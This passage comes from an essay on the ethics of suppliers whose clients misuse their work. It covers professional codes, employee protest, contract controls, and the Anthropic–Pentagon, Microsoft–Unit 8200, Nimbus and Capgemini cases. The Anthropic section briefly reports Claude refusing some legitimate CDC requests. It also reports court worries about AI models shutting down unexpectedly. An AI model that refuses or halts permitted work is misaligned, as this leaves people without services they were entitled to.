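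The consultants' code deals mainly with duties to the client and includes no general duty to avoid harming outsiders. Members promise to report malfeasance, dangerous behaviour and illegal activities, but only "if within the scope of my engagement". How much this covers may depend on how the contract describes the job. Suspicious prescribers were clearly within scope when Purdue hired McKinsey to map drug abuse, but a consultant could have argued that they were not when Purdue later hired the firm to raise revenue, although the danger to patients was the same. Management consultants also need no certificate to work, and those who never join IMC USA have not agreed to its code.

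### Enforcing the codes

Under the procedures ACM used in 2022, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days of the violation, although the chair of the ethics committee could accept later ones. ACM could also decline any complaint, for example because another organisation had a greater interest in the dispute. Six months is too short for a surveillance contract, since the first wrongful arrests might come to light a year after an engineer finished the tool. IEEE's bylaws (2022) allow five years, counted from discovery if the complainant could not have known sooner.

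ACM updated its policy in March 2024. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* lists dozens of meetings about complaints in the year to June 2024. But the committee also handles harassment complaints, and ACM keeps its proceedings largely confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has been disciplined for helping a harmful client. *Communications of the ACM* notes that some people want the society to disclose more of its findings because of its importance in computing. If a society never explains its decisions, other members cannot learn what conduct it considers a violation.

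People can also escape discipline by leaving the professional body. Under the enforcement rules in IMC USA's *Code of Ethics*, a case against a consultant who left before anyone complained can proceed only with the consultant's written agreement. James Mitchell was one of two psychologists who designed the CIA's brutal interrogation methods after 2001, and their company earned $81 million from the agency. The American Psychological Association could not expel him because he had resigned from it in 2006.

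None of the four codes lets a professional society punish the supplier itself. NSPE says that engineers have the same duties whatever kind of business employs them, and forbids them to use a company as a "cloak" for unethical acts. An engineer at the software firm therefore cannot excuse herself by saying that the company decided. But if she refuses the work, her directors can give it to someone who has never joined a professional society.

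IEEE's bylaws allow the society to support engineers whose livelihood is at risk because they followed its code, for instance by publishing a finding in their favour or taking part in a court case on a point of ethical principle. The society is not obliged to help, but an engineer facing dismissal would probably value that support more than the chance to have her manager expelled.

### Banning particular kinds of work

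Some professional bodies also oppose specific kinds of work. In December 2020 the American Institute of Architects barred its members from knowingly designing spaces for execution or torture, including prolonged solitary confinement. Following the UN, it defines prolonged solitary confinement as more than 15 consecutive days in which a prisoner spends at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact. Members who break the rule can lose their membership.

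Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility had campaigned for such a ban since 2012, but the institute rejected it in 2014. Helene Combs Dreiling, then its president, said that architects should not decide the question collectively, and that members who objected would leave these buildings to their colleagues. That would protect the objectors' consciences, but prisoners would still be held in the same cells. The institute reversed its decision in 2020, the year of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and linked the new rules to its commitment to racial justice.

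An execution chamber is easy to recognise from its plans, but a cell meant for one night may look identical to one meant for a year. The ban on solitary confinement therefore depends on what the architect knows about how prison officials intend to use the cell.

The psychologists' ban followed a scandal. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association, most of whose voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies, concluded that psychologists could ethically assist national security interrogations. Members who disagreed forced a ballot in 2008, and the majority voted to keep psychologists out of detention sites that violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent human rights organisation. The association did not make this an enforceable part of its ethics code. In 2014 the journalist James Risen published evidence of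 the association's links with the CIA's interrogation programme, and the association's board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His report, published in July 2015, found that association officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the ethics rules no stricter than the Pentagon wanted.

The next month the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. Larry James, a retired army colonel who had served as a psychologist at Guantánamo Bay, cast the only vote against. Military psychologists had long argued that their presence helped prevent abuse. Several people Hoffman criticised disputed his findings and sued for defamation. In 2018 the council also rejected, by 105 votes to 57, a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees at sites such as Guantánamo. The closer vote is understandable, because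 a detainee who needs treatment may have no other psychologist to turn to.

The American Anthropological Association objected to a military programme but did not ban its members from joining it. From 2007 the US Army's Human Terrain System sent social scientists to Iraq and Afghanistan with combat brigades, to help commanders understand local people. That October the association's executive board expressed disapproval, arguing that people could not freely refuse to answer researchers who arrived with soldiers, and that commanders might use the answers to choose targets. Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist who helped create the programme, argued that officers who understood a society would use less violence in it. An association commission that included anthropologists who worked with the military concluded in 2009 that the programme was not a legitimate exercise of anthropology.

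The association did not judge complaints against individuals, so it could not punish anthropologists who joined, and the army could hire other social scientists. The programme closed in 2014, after most American troops had left both countries, so the association deserves little credit for ending it. The psychologists' ban had a clearer effect. By the end of 2015 the US military had sharply reduced psychologists' role with detainees at Guantánamo in response to the new rules. Psychologists generally need a state licence to practise, so defying their association was probably riskier for them than for anthropologists.

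A ban gives an employee a simpler reason to refuse than a general duty does, but its wording has to cover the work in question. If ACM banned tools for tracking journalists, the invented firm could say that its tool was for finding wanted people. A ban on linking phone-location records to identity registers without a judge's approval for each search would cover the tool. Professional societies also have to consider competition law. A federal court ordered NSPE to drop a rule against competitive bidding because it interfered with engineers' rights under antitrust law. A ban on dangerous work should be easier to defend than a ban on competing over price, but a society whose members agree not to sell something would be wise to consult a lawyer first.

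### Lawyers and loyalty to the client

Engineers' codes require them to put the public first, whereas lawyers owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality. Elliott (2023), in *The corporate legal profession’s role in global corruption*, examines what happens when the client is corrupt. She describes an undercover investigation that the campaign group Global Witness published in 2016. Its investigator visited 13 American law firms, claiming to represent a foreign official who wanted to buy property and luxury goods in the United States anonymously. The investigator hinted strongly at the source of the money, using the phrase "black money". Most of the lawyers offered some initial advice on bringing it into the country, and only one refused outright to help.

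These were introductory meetings, and some of the lawyers might have turned the client away after proper checks. Elliott still thinks the hints should have made them pause, and that their expertise justifies holding them to a high standard of knowledge. She also cites interviews in which corporate finance lawyers in London distanced themselves from the results of their work, saying, for example, "it is not for me to judge".

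That attitude makes sense for a lawyer who defends someone accused of a crime. The accused has a right to a fair trial and needs someone on their side against the state, while a prosecutor argues the opposite case and a judge or jury decides. An official who has a lawyer help him set up a chain of offshore companies has no similar right to buy a house in secret, and nobody represents the citizens whose money he may have stolen.

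Professional rules in the United States forbid lawyers from helping clients do anything the lawyers know is criminal or fraudulent. Because this prohibition depends on what lawyers know, it can reward those who ask no questions. In August 2023 the American Bar Association amended its model rules to require lawyers to look into the facts before accepting or continuing work for a client. The change binds lawyers only once state authorities adopt it. Elliott favours collective remedies of this kind, including stricter standards from the profession's regulators. Such remedies would also protect honest lawyers from losing clients to less scrupulous firms.

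Management consultants have less excuse than lawyers for leaving clients to judge whether a project is acceptable, because the justice system requires that people can get a lawyer but not that ministries can get a consultant.

### Whether codes change conduct

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a company. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was built on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, on subjects such as collecting users' data and reporting problems, and for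 each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran software that hid their emissions during official tests. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 43% said they would build software to cheat a test, compared with 38% of those who had not.

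The experiment has several limitations. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the study compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect. In the scenario about reporting, for example, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the same option, but even that gap was not statistically significant. Finally, participants only said what they would do, with no manager pressing them and no salary at risk. Murphy-Hill said in a statement from his university, NC State (2018), that keeping a code up to date was still admirable.

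McNamara and colleagues did find that students who recognised the Volkswagen story answered differently. None of these 19 would have built the cheating software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. The researchers suggest that stories about real scandals might influence developers more than principles do. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, or may simply have learned that Volkswagen got caught.

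Later research suggests that many engineers see the ethical problem but lack the power to do anything about it. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21. Participants' concerns included military work and surveillance, but insecure jobs and their employers' incentives limited what they could do. In 2010, Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues pooled many studies of behaviour at work and found that merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference to the number of unethical choices, whereas enforcing one was associated with fewer. These findings fit the experience of the psychologists and anthropologists fairly well.

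A code may still help someone who already wants to refuse. According to Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, a young programmer said the ACM code had provided an answer to give if the boss ever made a certain kind of request again. McNamara and colleagues' questionnaire would not have detected this benefit, because none of the participants had to persuade a boss.

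### What an employee can do

Employees who protest against military work are a small fraction of the technology workforce, according to *In These Times*, a left-wing magazine sympathetic to their cause. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed American AI professionals in 2020, most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Opinions may have changed since then, because the survey predates the war in Gaza and the recent growth of military AI. Either way, the number of colleagues who object to a contract doesn't show an engineer whether it is wrong.

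Objecting is usually the first step. Suppose the software firm's managers ask an engineer to let police search without entering a warrant number. If she objects in writing and attaches the published report about the ministry, the directors can no longer plausibly claim that nobody told them. She should say what would satisfy her, such as keeping the warrant field, because managers can accept a specific request more easily than a general accusation.

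If they insist, she can refuse the task without resigning. On Farrell's account of cooperation, she must refuse if the task is itself part of the wrong, such as building a watch list of organisers. Refusing may achieve little if a colleague quickly finishes the work, and more if several engineers refuse together or only she understands the system. She can also lose her job for refusing. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees, and later more, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with Israel. Google said they had disrupted its offices. In October that year Microsoft dismissed an engineer, Hossam Nasr, the day after he organised a vigil for people killed in Gaza.

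An employee who reports the firm to an outside body may have to disclose confidential material. The ACM code lets computing professionals do this when the material is evidence of a breach of the law or of the code, but only to "appropriate authorities". That would cover a letter to the export regulator but probably not a leak to a newspaper. No code can protect her from a lawsuit, so she needs to know the law before she copies any files. British law, for example, protects workers who disclose information in the public interest that they reasonably believe shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's safety, provided they choose a suitable recipient. An employee who thinks a lawful contract is immoral has much less protection. Volkswagen's engineers, as McNamara and colleagues recount, objected to management but did not go to the authorities, and the cars continued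 to pollute.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, tried most of these options. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, recounts that Liguori, who worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient, returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and asked her immediate colleagues in writing how they could work on "AI for good" without discussing Nimbus. A senior manager refused to put the subject on a team meeting's agenda. Liguori then posted news articles on internal channels, and says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive to reject a deal with the Pentagon. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. Google has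 said its Nimbus work is not directed at sensitive military or intelligence tasks.

Liguori stopped working and formally resigned on 20 October. Her project was far from any military use, so her departure took no labour away from Nimbus. She objected that her team's good works improved the company's image, or, as she put it, that she was "building the nice face of the devil". If that was her contribution, resigning ended it, and speaking publicly may have begun to reverse it.

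Resigning also ends an employee's access to colleagues and information, which is a reason to object first, as Liguori did for about eight months. Some people cannot realistically leave, for instance because their visa depends on the job. Liguori said she had been prepared for dismissal but was more frightened of a lawsuit, because Google's staff sign a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company. She spoke out anyway. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the agreement against people who criticise Google after they leave.

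## Setting conditions, checking use and leaving a contract

Liguori could withdraw only her own labour by resigning from Google. A firm can refuse the work, accept it with limits, monitor how the client uses what it supplies, suspend the service, end the contract, and help to repair the harm. It usually has the most leverage before it signs, because the client does not yet have what it wants. A year later, the client already has the tool, and some of the firm's staff depend on the client's payments for their jobs.

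### Refusing, or accepting with limits

A refusal need not end the negotiation. The directors of the invented firm should tell the ministry in writing that they would come back if a judge really had to approve each search. If officials reject this condition, the directors have learned something about what the ministry wants, and the firm's work has not harmed any journalists in the meantime.

If the firm does sign, it has four main ways to limit misuse.

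| Control | What the software firm could require | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | No searches for people because of their reporting or organising | The police break the rule unseen, or call the reporter a suspect |
| Audit right | An outside auditor reads a sample of searches every month | The ministry withholds files as secret, or the auditor cannot tell why the police wanted someone |
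| Kill switch | The firm hosts the tool and can cut off access | The ministry moves its data first, or the firm dares not use the switch |
| Staged delivery | One police district gets the tool six months before the rest | The police behave well until the trial ends |

Use restrictions often fail because of their wording. A clause that allows any lawful use gives no protection in a country whose law lets the police track anyone. A rule that every search must include a court order number is easier to enforce, because the software can reject searches without a number and an auditor can check the numbers against court records.

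If 3% of searches are wrongful, an auditor who reads 100 chosen at random will very probably come across a wrongful one, but may not recognise it. If the police disguise four out of five wrongful searches by entering a false reason, only 0.6% of searches will look suspicious, and the auditor will have to read about 500 to be as likely to notice one. The auditor also has to choose the sample, because reading more files will not help much if the ministry chooses them.

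A kill switch works only if the firm hosts the tool or the tool needs the firm's permission to run. Cutting off the whole police force would also stop the search for a kidnapped child, so the directors will hesitate, and officials will know it. A threat to suspend service is more believable if the firm can cut off a single police unit. Deciding in advance what will trigger a suspension, such as three confirmed searches for journalists, also helps by preventing the sales team from reopening the question later.

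In staged delivery, the firm learns from a small trial before it supplies the rest. A district with a tenth of the country's searches would make 500 in six months, and at the reported rate 15 of them would be wrongful. The police would almost certainly know that the rest of the contract depended on the result, so finding no wrongful searches would offer little reassurance. The firm may also have borrowed or hired because it expected the later payments, which makes it harder to stop after a bad trial.

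These controls depend on one another. The firm needs audits to know when to use the kill switch, and the ministry can ignore the audits if the firm has no kill switch.

### When audits would make supplying less harmful

Suppose audits would halve the ministry's misuse. The firm's tool would then lead to 450 wrongful searches over three years, compared with an expected 540 if the firm refused and left the work to a likely rival. On these figures, supplying the tool would prevent 90 wrongful searches.

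The comparison assumes that the rival would accept no audits. If it accepted the same audits, a refusal would lead to only 270 wrongful searches, and supplying would be clearly worse. The table shows how far each of the other assumptions can change, with the rest held fixed, before refusing becomes the less harmful choice.

| Assumption | Figure used | Refusing is less harmful if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
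| Share of misuse that audits prevent | 50% | Below 40% |
| Chance that the audits work at all | 100% | Below 80% |
| Chance that a rival steps in | 80% | Below about 67% |
| Rival's delay | 9 months | Above 13.5 months |

The second row should worry the directors most, because they would have to be more than 80% confident that a ministry which persecutes journalists would let outsiders read its files for three years. The third row also leaves little margin. If a public refusal lowered the chance of a rival to 68%, as in the earlier example with four competitors, the expected number of searches after a refusal would be about 461, and the advantage of supplying would shrink from 90 searches to 11.

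A critic could accept every figure and still think the firm should refuse the work. Williams's objection applies, since the firm would be helping with the 450 searches and only failing to prevent the 540, and the two totals include different people. The ministry could also use the audits to reassure judges and foreign donors while the police continued to make 150 wrongful searches a year.

An advantage of 90 searches seems too small and uncertain to outweigh these objections. But if the audits would prevent 90% of the misuse, supplying would lead to 90 wrongful searches instead of 540. A firm that refused then would owe the 450 people it could have spared a better explanation than its wish to avoid involvement in the wrongful searches.

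### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic, an American AI company, tried to keep usage limits that a government client no longer wanted. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

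In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

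On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. In March the company was formally designated a supply chain risk under two different laws.

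The government mainly argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. He also warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank that supports the government's position, Thayer (2026) argued that the military faces too much uncertainty when an essential AI vendor reserves control over lawful uses. The worry had a small precedent in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

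Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, although the department was free to choose another vendor.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September in a separate case about the other designation, ruling two to one that Hegseth had acted reasonably. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

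The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case. For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors.

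The lack of a kill switch is a good reason not to fear that Anthropic would sabotage an operation, but it is less reassuring about whether Claude would refuse at a bad moment, since the company's training shapes what the model will do. The department can test for such refusals before it installs a model, though no test covers every situation. A stated limit is easier to reconcile with democratic control than a hidden one, because officials who dislike it can buy from someone else.

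If Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, it cannot tell whether the military is keeping its promise. The limit on surveillance protects only Americans. The Institute for Human Rights and Business notes in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that, before the dispute, the military used the company's technology in lethal operations, which the limits allowed. It calls Anthropic's position contradictory but credits the company with keeping to its stated limits at great financial cost. Anthropic puts the lost business in the billions of dollars.

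Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* quotes a March 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, under which OpenAI's systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The word "intentionally" leaves room for an analyst to gather Americans' data while looking for something else, and the clause does not protect people in other countries. Privacy International objects that the companies treat foreigners as acceptable collateral. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic, privately dismissed the safeguards OpenAI said it had obtained as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

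### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms prohibited the mass surveillance of civilians and, unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could switch off its service. But it did not know whether its client was complying. In May 2025, after reports that Israel's military was using its technology in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said that two reviews, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that the technology had been used to harm people there. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

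On 6 August the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), the system reportedly recorded millions of calls a day, and intelligence sources said officers used them to prepare airstrikes. Leaked documents indicated that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

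Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Investigators had used Microsoft's own records, including accounts, internal documents and emails, and had not looked at anything the ministry stored. Smith thanked the *Guardian* for information that Microsoft could not obtain itself.

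So Microsoft already held enough evidence to act on, but its earlier reviews had missed it. According to IHRB, the best-informed employees had disclosed the least. Some staff in Israel had worked directly with the unit to adapt Azure, and some had previously served in it. They may also have had legal reasons for keeping quiet. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that Microsoft is changing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. An audit that relies on asking such employees what a client is doing will often fail.

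Microsoft says it did not look at the stored content because it was protecting its customers' privacy. That rule is sensible when the customer is a hospital or a newspaper, but less so when a spy agency is storing other people's phone calls, because it then protects the agency from the people whose privacy it has invaded. Inspecting the files would also have caused problems, since Microsoft staff would have been listening to intercepted calls. A supplier could reduce this conflict by agreeing with the customer, before signing, that an independent inspector may examine files when there is serious evidence of abuse.

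A supplier can notice unusual demand without reading its customer's data. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, sent with other rights groups, cites leaked documents showing that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Azure's AI tools 64 times as much as in September 2023. Microsoft would have been justified in asking what the tools were for, though an army at war might have many reasons for such an increase.

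Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the factual findings unchanged. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, regular reviews of its policies as circumstances change, and more guidance for staff. It had also set up a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The summary does not name Unit 8200 or list the services that Microsoft disabled.

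Access Now and the other signatories had asked for much more. They wanted the full findings and a review of Microsoft's work for other Israeli units, including an air force unit that reportedly manages a database of potential targets. They also cited an estimated 19,000 hours of engineering support to Israeli military intelligence during the war. The National reported that in December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders voted down a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked.

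Microsoft was right to consider its services separately. Office software for a defence ministry is much less directly connected to an airstrike than an archive of intercepted calls is, and the company also helps protect Israel from cyberattacks. But because Microsoft has not disclosed which services it cut off, outsiders cannot judge whether it chose the right ones.

Suspending a service keeps some leverage, because the client may change its conduct to get the service back. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. But the ministry apparently had another option, because the *Guardian*'s sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the surveillance continued without Microsoft.

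### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google may be unable to cut off part of Israel's defence ministry, as Microsoft did. In 2021 they signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement to provide cloud services to Israel's public bodies. Breese reports that the contract prevents either company from shutting down its services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. Microsoft was not part of Nimbus and sold to the ministry on ordinary commercial terms, so it could cut off one unit for breaking those terms.

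A government has good reasons to want such a promise. If tax records and hospital systems run on a foreign company's servers, a boycott campaign or a change of chief executive could leave citizens without services they need. But the reported terms cover a spy agency as well as a hospital. A better contract would guarantee civilian services and let the supplier suspend service to any government body that an independent panel finds is using it for serious abuses.

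Google and Amazon could still break the contract and pay damages, and a court might refuse to enforce a promise to assist a crime. But a company that has signed away its power to suspend service can't convincingly claim that it is staying to influence its client. It gave up most of its influence when it signed, and it is responsible for that decision even if it knew of no abuse at the time.

Breese recounts that, according to documents leaked to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2025, the two companies also agreed to use a secret code to alert Israel if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over its data. When a supplier cannot or will not inspect what a client stores, a court order may be the only way for outsiders to see it. A client warned of such an order can contest it, which may be legitimate, but can also move the evidence.

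### Capgemini's American unit

Capgemini, a French technology and consulting company, chose to leave altogether. In December 2025 its American subsidiary, Capgemini Government Solutions, won a contract to provide "skip tracing" (finding people whose whereabouts are unknown) for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Petitjean (2026), in *How a top French corporation got involved in helping Trump's ICE*, reported that the work began with a payment of $4.8 million and could bring in up to $365 million, with earnings rising with the number of migrants the unit located.

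Governments are entitled to enforce immigration law, so the contract would make Capgemini complicit only in whatever ICE did wrongfully with the information. Critics accused ICE of arbitrary arrests, and in January 2026 federal immigration officers shot dead two US citizens in Minneapolis. Pay tied to results makes wrongful arrests more likely, because a contractor paid for each person found has little reason to check a doubtful address. A flat fee with penalties for mistakes would have been safer.

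Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, said that he had only recently learned of the contract. The subsidiary did classified work, so American rules kept it separate from its foreign owner. Washington Technology's *Capgemini to sell U.S. government unit over ICE work* quotes him as saying that independent American directors controlled the subsidiary's board and that the parent had no access to its technical operations or classified contracts. Managers told staff that the new contract was not yet operating, because of an appeal.

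Other evidence suggests that the parent could have known a good deal. Petitjean found that an earlier contract had been quietly amended on 9 October 2025 to add more than $7 million of skip tracing for ICE. Capgemini had worked with the agency since at least 2007, and boasted on its website of helping ICE to reduce the time and cost of removing "all removable illegal aliens". The company deleted that page after Petitjean's article appeared. According to Washington Technology, ICE accounted for 65.3% of the unit's unclassified contract revenue over the previous year.

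The security rules may well explain why nobody in Paris knew how the unit would find people, but not why they didn't know who its biggest client was, since anyone could have found that in public spending records. Ezzat may not have known about the December contract, but his company should have known what kind of work its subsidiary was bidding for.

After protests from employees and pressure from the French government, the board met on 31 January. The next day Capgemini (2026) announced that it would sell the unit because American restrictions prevented it from exercising "appropriate control". The unit brought in 0.4% of the group's revenue. In September Capgemini agreed to sell the unit to ITC Federal, an American company that serves homeland security and defence agencies. ABC Bourse's *Capgemini a finalisé la cession de sa filiale CGS à ITC Federal* (2026) reports that the sale was complete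 by 30 September and that the price is undisclosed.

#### What a sale changes

The sale ended Capgemini's part in any future work for ICE, but it probably did little for the people ICE is trying to find. A buyer normally takes over a unit's staff and contracts, and ITC Federal already specialises in this kind of client. Capgemini (2026) did not mention the skip-tracing contract when it announced the deal. If the contract passed to the new owner, the same employees may continue the work.

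Capgemini may also have profited from work it had disowned. The price of a business depends partly on what its contracts are expected to earn, so the seller receives some of that income in advance. In *M&A Impact Snapshot*, a note for government contractors, Leichtman predicted that the unit's federal contracts would attract strong interest from buyers.

Closing the unit, or withdrawing from the ICE contract before the sale, would have removed a supplier, whereas the sale left it operating under a new owner. But closure or withdrawal might have delayed ICE only briefly. Several companies had won parts of the same programme, including one with a contract worth up to $200 million, and they could have taken on more. Closure would also have eliminated the jobs of employees who had nothing to do with immigration, and the unit's independent directors might have resisted. If withdrawal was impossible,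 Capgemini could still have looked for a buyer willing to give up the skip tracing, or given away the part of the sale price that reflected it.

A sale is easier to defend when the new owner will have more control over the client's conduct than the old one. An American owner might be able to supervise classified work that Capgemini, as a French parent company, could not see. That would be an improvement if the owner used it to prevent abuses, but nothing in the announcement suggests that Capgemini made this a condition of the sale.

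### What a supplier owes after it leaves

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a supplier that leaves a contract still owes its share of any remedy for harm it contributed to, and victims may need its help more once the client has no reason to cooperate. The joint letter to Microsoft asked how the company would compensate Palestinians for any harm it had contributed to. The five reforms in Microsoft's final summary all concern its future conduct, and none offers anything to the people whose calls the unit recorded. Microsoft has not accepted that it contributed to their injuries. It also cannot identify them, since it never examined the recordings.

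A departing supplier's records are often the most valuable thing it has. A search log can help an imprisoned reporter prove why the police arrested her, so the software firm should keep a secure copy after the contract ends. It should negotiate the right to do so at the start, because a ministry is unlikely to grant it after losing the tool. The firm should also contact people carefully, since a letter to a reporter's home could put her in further danger. Going through a lawyer or press freedom group she trusts would be safer.

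The software firm should spend its fee on the people harmed, rather than just give it up. BCG said it would take no payment for its Gaza work, which meant that it did not profit, but refunding a client does nothing for the victims. Suppose the software firm leaves after one year of audited service, in which the police made 150 wrongful searches. If half of those sent an innocent person to prison, as assumed earlier, and a legal defence costs €10,000 (also an invented figure), the firm would need €750,000 to defend all 75 people. Its share might be smaller, since the ministry is the principal wrongdoer, but the ministry will probably pay nothing. The directors should set the money aside from the ministry's first payments, while the firm still has the income.
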